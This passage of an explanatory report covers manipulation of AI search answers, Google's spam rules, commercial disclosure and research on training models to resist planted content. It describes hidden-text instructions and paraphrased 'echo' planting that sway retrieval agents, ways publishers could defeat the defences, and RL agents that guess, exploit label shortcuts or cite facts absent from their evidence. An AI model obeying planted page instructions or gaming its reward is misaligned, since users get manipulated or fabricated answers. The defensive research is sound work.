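Platforms can also make rules for publishers. Google changed its spam policies on 15 May 2026, after Germain's test, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that this covers spam tactics meant to get a site or brand featured in those answers.

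The policy prohibits several practices that match methods from the experiments and campaigns described earlier. It bans hidden text, like the instructions that Nestaas and colleagues put on their pages, and content placed on hacked sites. It also bans buying an expired domain mainly to exploit its ranking, and producing many pages of little value to manipulate rankings, whether or not AI wrote them.

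Many of these rules depend on purpose, which is hard to prove. If a company publishes 50 pages to answer real questions, they could look the same as pages written to capture search traffic. Forums and comment sections are allowed, but the link spam rules cover comments with optimized links. A recommendation without a link, like the 13 words in the Cornell Tech experiment, would be harder to catch.

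Google's policy page describes penalties but gives no count of sites punished for targeting AI answers. Google had finished rolling out a spam update in June, according to news published alongside Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses*, but that doesn't show whether manipulation of AI answers fell. The policy applies only to Google Search, so a page that Google removes could still appear in another company's product.

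Google bans automated queries made without its permission. The ban covers GEO firms that test their clients' rankings, but it could also hinder outside researchers who audit AI Overviews.

### Disclosing commercial influence

A page can follow every spam rule and still be marketing. In a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Wen and colleagues argue that AI search undermines advertising rules, such as the US requirement that paid advertisements be clearly labeled. When a company places promotion in reviews and forum posts, a model may treat it as evidence and repeat it as neutral advice, which gives companies that hide their motives an advantage over those that advertise openly.

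One proposal is to put a label on the answer itself whenever a source that shaped it has a significant commercial connection. If an answer recommended an office chair based on a review containing affiliate links, which pay the reviewer for sales, the user would see a short note disclosing the links and explaining that a commercial tie does not make the information wrong. The proposal also includes a panel explaining why the system chose its sources and an option to see alternative evidence.

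One objection to labeling commercial influence is that no system can detect it reliably, and that labels reduce trust in accurate pages. Wen and colleagues reply that platforms should label only clear cases, such as affiliate links or the tag that websites use to mark sponsored links, and should monitor false positives. This would keep mistakes rare, but honest publishers supply most of those clear signs themselves, so a reviewer who declares a payment would get a label while one who hides it would not. They therefore also want platforms to demote or exclude sources that hide commercial influence, which again requires a reliable way to detect it.

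Supporters of disclosure argue that better technical defences would not make it unnecessary, because those defences target false or malicious content and commercial promotion is often accurate. C-GEO Guard, for example, is designed to let honest optimization through.

### The cost to small publishers

A publisher can get a low reputation score simply because the rating system lacks information about it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's reranking method gives an unknown source 0.35, less than the 0.40 it gives a post by an ordinary user. Established sites also have an advantage on Google, which generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain.

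Such scores can also reinforce themselves, because a search engine can't learn whether an unfamiliar site is reliable unless it sometimes shows that site. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon let their system adjust its reliability values after each question, using simulated feedback based on the correct results. After ten questions, the value for government sources had risen from 0.90 to 0.995. The values for blogs and unknown sources had not changed, because the system never placed them in the top five and so got no feedback on them.

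Supporters of strict filters can reply that manipulation also hurts small honest publishers. A specialist who writes one careful page has little chance against a competitor who can buy 13 posts for $14. Some caution about unknown sites is also reasonable, since scammers often use new ones. That justifies a small reduction in an unknown site's score, but the multiplicative formula cuts it by 65%.

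Judging a site by its text makes its fame matter less. Eldifrawi and colleagues rated new sites fairly well from their articles alone, and C-GEO Guard works without the publisher's name. But text filters also treat some sources unfairly. Pangram's errors fell mainly on AI-written pages, and a small business without a copywriter may need AI more than a newspaper does. The provenance check in *Evidence Laundering* can merge independent reports. Blocking forums, as the Cornell Tech researchers tried, excludes individuals who write from experience.

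Publishers can contest some of Google's decisions. Under its policy on third-party content that exploits a host site's reputation, Google notifies affected sites and lets them appeal, and eligible sites can take a dispute to mediation. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't impose manual penalties under this policy, but may instead rank the disputed section on its own merits, separately from the rest of the site. Publishers filtered out of an AI search product get no notice, appeal or mediation unless the company provides them. The laboratory in the ranking example would see only that answers never cite it. Wen and colleagues want regulators to require companies to disclose in general terms how they decide which sources are eligible, which would give the laboratory something specific to challenge.

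## Training models to judge sources under manipulation

Training changes how a model responds to the sources that get past filters and ratings, so developers first have to decide what response they want.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, both cover instructions in retrieved material. The first version of the Model Spec, as quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to assume that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions in them as information. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, likewise want Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information instead of orders.

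These rules cover hidden text instructing a model to recommend a camera, but they don't settle whether the model should believe a page's false claim that the camera won an award. The constitution comes closer to this problem with its guidance that Claude should match its trust in a channel of information to how easily someone could corrupt it. The web is easy to corrupt because almost anyone can write to it.

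OpenAI has since changed its rules to let models treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority in some cases, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this change to October 2025. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

Documents like Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe a goal, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always meet it. On its help pages, Anthropic tells users to review the sources Claude cites, because the quality of an answer depends on them.

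### Whether a trust label should change the answer

Researchers disagree about what a well-trained model should do with a trust label. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced credibility-aware generation, which trains a model to consider each document's credibility so that doubtful documents influence the answer less. According to *CrEst* (2025), the method improves performance significantly but needs people to supply the labels.

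*CrEst* replaces the human labels with an estimate based on how closely each document agrees with the others retrieved for the same question. That saves work, but it seems poorly suited to manipulated search results. If eight of nine retrieved pages paraphrase the same false claim, they will agree with each other, and the ninth will look like the outlier.

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, propose a different rule for fact-checking models. The content of the evidence should decide the verdict, while source labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it requests more evidence. They point out that labels can be wrong, outdated or tampered with. They argue that nothing is lost under this rule, because doubts about a source can still lower the model's confidence or prompt a further search.

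That last argument is weakest when two sources contradict each other. Suppose two pages disagree about whether a supplement interacts with a drug, and exactly one is right. If pages with a high trust label are right 90% of the time and pages with a low trust label 40% of the time, independently of each other, the odds favour the high-trust page by 0.9 × 0.6 to 0.1 × 0.4, or 13.5 to 1. A model that ignored the labels would lose this information. But if someone had swapped the labels, a model that followed them would pick the wrong page with the same confidence. Whether a model should follow or ignore the labels therefore depends on how well the system protects them and whether the content alone can settle the question.

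Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible. For example, a system could reasonably abstain when it has only low-trust sources. They therefore count abstentions separately from reversals, which are harder to justify under any rule.

### Swapping the labels

Their test, TrustSwap, gives a model a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with a source name and a trust label. It then swaps the high and low labels, leaves the text and names unchanged, and runs the model again. Each time, the model gives a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a yes or no on whether it needs more evidence. The researchers used 1,584 claims from three datasets, including CONFACT, and two prompts, for six settings in total. They counted a changed verdict only if the model was at least 70% confident before or after the swap.

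Confidence and requests for evidence moved in the expected direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, so the models did interpret the labels as intended. But the swap also changed 4% to 23% of verdicts by Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, depending on the setting. It changed up to 50% of verdicts by Veri-R1, a fact-checking model that another team had trained, although the researchers used their own prompt format instead of Veri-R1's.

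In one example, two passages from the US immigration agency's website supported a claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. When the passages' labels were changed from high to low, the model lowered its confidence from 0.95 to between 0.3 and 0.5, requested more evidence, and changed its verdict from "supported" to "not enough information". The first two responses were right under the researchers' rule and the third was wrong, though many people would accept the third too. The verdict change in another example, about social distancing at John Lewis's funeral, is harder to defend. Raising the label on a Facebook passage changed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted", with confidence at 0.95 both times. Such reversals made up 13% to 40% of the changed verdicts in the main setting, which used real-world claims and a neutral prompt.

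Stating the rule in the prompt did not help. It raised the rate of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons, in one case from 8.9% to 20.0%. Nearly all of those changes were abstentions. The prompt also advised the models to ask for more evidence rather than commit when they had only low-trust sources, so they were partly following instructions.

The researchers then tried reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Their reward covered the format of the reply, the correctness of the verdict and the citation of evidence, but not trust. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this training raised the rate of changed verdicts in all six settings. In the main setting, the rate rose from 10.5% to 15.0%, while accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. The increase in changed verdicts came entirely from abstentions, since reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%.

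The training data may partly explain this effect. It contained only 311 claims, and the evidence refuted every claim that had a low-trust source. A model could therefore earn reward by using the source labels, even though the reward was not calculated from them. It is unknown whether RL on data without that pattern would have the same effect.

The proposed remedy, trust-swap augmentation, shows the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, and rewards it for giving the same verdict both times. The reward does not depend on how confident the model is or whether it asks for evidence. The table shows the share of confident verdicts that changed in the main setting.

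| Model size | Before training | After ordinary RL | After RL with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 7.6% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% |

With the 4-billion-parameter model, the remedy significantly reduced changed verdicts in four of the six settings, by 7% to 35% relative to ordinary RL, without reducing accuracy. In the main setting, ordinary RL had raised the rate of changed verdicts, and the remedy brought it back to roughly its level before training. The reduction came from fewer abstentions, while the rate of reversals stayed the same. The model also changed its verdict less often when the researchers removed the labels, so it had learned something more general than the swap itself.

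The remedy had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model in any setting. In the main setting, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.3. The larger model trained for the same number of steps at a quarter of the learning rate, so it may have learned less from the swapped examples, but nobody has tested this.

### Answering as if the claim appeared once

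Schuster and colleagues' experiments with repeated tables suggest another training target. If printing a table twice adds no evidence, a model should give the same answer as when the table appears once. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B to do this, using a frozen copy of the model as its teacher.

The teacher sees two conflicting tables, one from each source, and gives a probability to each answer. The student, a trainable copy of the same model, sees the same pair and also a version in which one table appears twice. Its training minimises

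loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The first term discourages the student from changing its ordinary answers, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when it reads a table twice.

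Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 0.60. The student gives it 0.55 without repetition but 0.25 when the social media user's table appears twice. The two divergences are about 0.005 and 0.274, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.274, or about 0.22. If the student learned to assign 0.55 in both cases, the loss would fall to about 0.005.

The training used 1,500 pairs of tables about 12 invented subjects, attributed to newspapers and individuals. The test covered 361 other subjects and used governments and social media users as sources, neither of which the student model had seen in training. The researchers averaged seven runs. They tested the retrained model with a prompt asking it to consider the sources' credibility, so the figures reflect both the retraining and the prompt.

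Before training, repeating a table with no source shifted the model's preference by 45.9 percentage points when the competing table came from a government source. After training, the shift was 9.55 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. When the government was compared with social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

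The method makes a model consistent but not necessarily right. The teacher is an earlier version of the same model, so if that version relied on a bad source, the student learns to rely on it too. But the developer doesn't need to know which source is correct or decide which sources a model should prefer.

### How echoes end a search

Unlike a model that is given two tables to read, a search agent has to find its evidence. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, paraphrased copies of a claim, which they call echoes, often led models to stop searching before they found it. They tested five untrained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven search agents that other teams had trained with RL. The questions needed several steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. One Wikipedia passage, the primary evidence, stated the answer and remained available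 throughout.

Eight echoes of a false answer overturned 58% to 73% of the answers the agents had got right without them. The 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Search-R1, an RL-trained agent, averaged 2.49 searches per question on the original collection and about 1.9 with eight echoes added. The drop was the same whether the echoes were true or false, so the agent was stopping at the first passages that contained an answer.

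With one echo, Qwen2.5-7B found the primary evidence for 53% of the questions it could otherwise answer. With eight, it found the evidence for only 20%, and it adopted the false answer in 31% of the runs that found the evidence and 70% of those that didn't. Missing evidence can't fully explain the harm from extra echoes, because even among runs that missed it, the model adopted the false answer 52% of the time with one echo and 70% with eight. The extra copies may have crowded out other useful passages, or the model may be biased toward repeated claims.

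Ordinary RL for search agents usually gives a reward only when the answer exactly matches the correct one. Training Qwen2.5-7B this way had mixed effects. With eight echoes, it found the primary evidence on 15.9% of all questions, up from 7.1%, but the share of its correct answers that the echoes overturned rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. When the researchers hid the evidence, the trained model abstained only 1.4% of the time, down from 49.2%. This drop is predictable because a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

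The same reward can't distinguish an answer based on retrieved pages from one that the model made up and happened to get right. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that in 11% to 16% of cases, three earlier RL-trained agents reasoned from facts that weren't in the information they had been given. Their method has the agent keep retrieved information separate from its recollections and declare which it used, and rewards answers that match the declared source. This reduced the rate to about 4%.

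### Training on altered collections

Yang and colleagues built EchoSpec to teach an agent to ignore echoes. It alters the collection of documents in five ways, and the right response to each is known in advance.

| Alteration | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary evidence | Same answer |
| Add echoes of a false answer | Same answer |
| Add echoes of the true answer | Same answer |
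| Edit the primary evidence to state a different answer | The new answer |
| Hide the primary evidence and other passages that reveal the answer | Abstain |

The true and false echoes use identical text apart from the answer, so an agent has to check the primary evidence. It can't succeed by relying on the echoes' style or by assuming that anything repeated is false.

Agents rarely do this unprompted, and RL can only reinforce behaviour that sometimes occurs, so the first stage of training supplies examples. The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter model a hint naming the articles it should check, had it answer the questions, and kept the successful runs. In these, the model had to reach the primary evidence or search at least three times before abstaining. It also had to find each article's name in the question or an earlier passage, and never mention the hint. The researchers then deleted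 the hints and trained the smaller model to imitate the 3,582 runs they had kept. Without hints, the 32-billion-parameter model was itself misled by eight echoes 63% of the time.

The second stage is RL with a reward that puts a price on wrong answers:

- +1 for a correct answer after retrieving the primary evidence, or for abstaining when the evidence is hidden
- +0.25 for a correct answer without having retrieved the primary evidence
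- 0 for abstaining on a question that the collection can answer
- −λ for a wrong answer, with λ = 0.1

The agent also gets a bonus for retrieving the primary evidence and the articles that lead to it. It gets this bonus whether it then answers or abstains, which encourages searching without encouraging guesses.

Suppose the agent has retrieved the primary evidence and believes its answer is right with probability p. Its expected reward for answering is

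p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, which means

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ).

With λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%, so an agent that is only 20% sure should still answer. A developer who wanted answers only above 80% confidence would need λ = 4. With λ = 0, as in ordinary exact-match training, the threshold is zero and the agent should always guess.

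If the agent hasn't found the primary evidence, the threshold for answering rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.35, or about 29%, because a correct answer then earns only 0.25. This calculation applies only if the evidence is available. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the evidence is hidden, abstaining has an expected reward of 0.1, and answering has a higher expected reward only if the agent's confidence is above 0.2 ÷ 0.35, or 57%. An agent that has searched without success therefore has a much stronger reason to abstain than under the basic formula.

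The usual reinforcement learning algorithm scores each attempt at a question by subtracting the average reward across several attempts and dividing by the standard deviation. The division can cancel out the size of the penalty for wrong answers, λ. If three attempts abstain (reward 0) and three are wrong (reward −λ), the average is −λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2. The abstentions then score +1 and the wrong answers −1 whatever λ is, so in this case a small penalty and a large one train the agent identically. When the researchers kept the division, the agent abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. EchoSpec subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

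### What the trained agents could do

The table compares results before and after EchoSpec training. The first column of figures shows the share of otherwise correct answers that eight echoes overturned. The next two columns cover all the test questions with eight echoes in the collection, and the last covers questions with the evidence hidden.

| Model | Answers overturned | Primary evidence retrieved | Correct answers | Abstained, evidence hidden |
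|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.5% → 30.4% | 5.1% → 22.5% | 2.8% → 12.4% | 36.3% → 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% → 28.9% | 7.1% → 25.8% | 5.5% → 16.7% | 49.2% → 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% → 30.6% | 10.8% → 26.5% | 3.8% → 17.2% | 5.0% → 52.5% |

After training, echoes overturned about half as many answers. Of the two larger models, one retrieved the primary evidence nearly four times as often as before and the other two and a half times as often, but they still missed it in about three-quarters of cases. Echoes still reduced the trained Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, from about 27% with none to 16.7% with eight.

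Abstention improved less evenly. The trained Llama model abstained on 52.5% of questions when the evidence was hidden and 25.0% when it was available, a useful difference. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6% and 27.8%, respectively, which suggests it often couldn't tell the two situations apart.

Resistance to echoes depended on both training stages. Eight echoes overturned 47.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers after the first stage alone and 69.4% after the penalty-based RL alone, which was more than before any training. With both stages, setting the penalty for wrong answers to zero left the share of overturned answers at about 29%, but cut abstention on questions with hidden evidence from 37.6% to 20.6%.

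TrustRAG, a filter that groups similar passages and removes suspected plants, did better than training on one measure, reducing the share of overturned answers to 22.8% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. But the model got only 9.4% of questions right, because removing echoes doesn't retrieve the passage they displaced. TrustRAG also discarded honest copies of the primary evidence, which slightly lowered accuracy when the collection contained only honest copies. Combining it with EchoSpec gave 12.8% overturned and 19.0% correct, so the two seem to fix different parts of the problem.

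### Rewarding independent sources

EchoSpec rewards an agent for finding one known passage. Most questions on the web can't be settled by a single passage, so an agent has to combine several sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* trains a reward model, which scores another model's outputs, to check whether those sources are independent.

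The problem is common in a deployed product. The researchers at Peking University, Tencent and Renmin University audited 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed a check for correctness. In 85 of them (33.2%), the cited sources traced back to too few separate original sources. Another 32 ignored a conflict among the retrieved pages. Training that rewards only correct answers would not have penalized either fault.

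The reward model works through up to six checks and stops at the first failure:

1. A main claim cites a relevant page.
2. At least two cited sources support it.
3. Those sources trace to at least two independent roots.
4. The answer has noticed any conflict among the sources.
5. The answer describes the agreement without exaggerating it, or attributes each side of a conflict to its sources.
6. If there is a conflict, the answer weighs the sources' authority, their dates and their internal consistency.

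An answer's score is the number of the check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. Few ordinary answers reach the later checks, so the researchers rewrote answers, and added documents where necessary, to spread the scores more evenly. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate a larger model's explanations, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reach the right verdicts. The share of 1,160 test answers that it scored exactly right rose from 38.3% to 83.9%. The best model they tested without this training, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6% but has 80 times as many parameters.

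The researchers then used the small reward model to train Qwen3-8B to write better-grounded answers. The search results were fixed, so only the writing could improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a separate model, scored the answers to 512 questions. The average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers scoring 5 or more rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

Much of that gain came from the first check. The number of answers that failed to cite a relevant page fell from 186 to 20. More answers failed the third check, which tests independence (172, up from 123), because more of them reached it. The failure rate at that check fell from 43% to 35%. The model therefore got somewhat better at finding independent support, but the rise in the average score makes that improvement look larger than it was. Some of the remaining failures were unavoidable, since no honest rewriting can produce a second independent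 source if all the retrieved pages rely on one press release.

The reward also does not check whether the answer is true, and an answer can cite two independent sources that are both mistaken. The reward is meant to be used alongside a test of correctness.

### Frontier models, the live web and publishers who adapt

Researchers tested the four methods in the table below only on models much smaller than those in the leading AI search products, and none of the trained models searched the live web.

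| Training method | Largest model trained | What the model read |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped trust labels | 8 billion parameters | Evidence supplied by the researchers |
| Consistency under repetition | 4 billion parameters | Tables about invented subjects |
| EchoSpec | 8 billion parameters | Wikipedia passages from 2018 |
| Rewards for independent sources | 8 billion parameters | Saved web pages, some with added documents |

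It is unclear how well either method would work on larger models. The benefit of swapping labels disappeared between 4 and 8 billion parameters, whereas EchoSpec worked about equally well from 3 to 8 billion. EchoSpec depended on a stronger teacher, however. When Qwen2.5-7B generated its own training examples from the hints, eight echoes still overturned 51.5% of its answers, compared with 28.9% when the 32-billion-parameter model generated the examples. A company training its most capable model would have no stronger model to use as a teacher, although that model might generate good enough examples itself.

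Companies may already train their products in similar ways without publishing the results. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant gave better-contextualised results from web searches, but the release notes include no measurements of how the model performs on manipulated pages.

EchoSpec comes closest to testing whether training transfers to another search engine. The trained Qwen2.5-7B did about as well with two retrieval methods it had not trained on, one of them BM25, and had 25% to 29% of its answers overturned. But these methods drew on the same passages. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a live search engine adds changing rankings, pages that compete for position and hacked sites.

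None of the experiments included a publisher who studies the trained model and changes tactics, and each method has a weakness such a publisher could exploit. A model trained to follow credibility labels can be manipulated by anyone who obtains a good label, for example by buying a respected domain. A model trained to keep labels out of its verdict resists that tactic, but well-written false evidence sways the model equally whatever site it appears on. The retraining against repetition used exact copies, and its developers don't know whether it would work on reworded ones. A reward for independent roots gives publishers a reason to invent separate surveys.

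EchoSpec's echoes are claims without evidence, so a publisher could respond by writing something that looks like primary evidence. Editing the real primary source would work even better, because one of the five alterations trains the agent to accept whatever the edited primary passage says. That is the right response to a genuine correction but the wrong one to vandalism. The remaining protection then depends on how hard it is to alter the page, and this may be very easy on a site that anyone can edit.

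EchoSpec's training protected the agent less when a different model wrote the echoes. The training echoes came from Qwen3-32B. The trained Qwen2.5-7B agent had 19.0% of its answers overturned on test echoes from Qwen3-32B and 38.8% on echoes from Microsoft's Phi-4, even though Phi-4's echoes had not been optimized to fool the agent. The agent found the primary evidence almost as often in both tests. The difference came from cases where it didn't find that evidence, in which it abstained 30.6% of the time with Qwen3-32B's echoes but 15.2% with Phi-4's. Part of what it had learned was therefore to distrust Qwen3-32B's phrasing.
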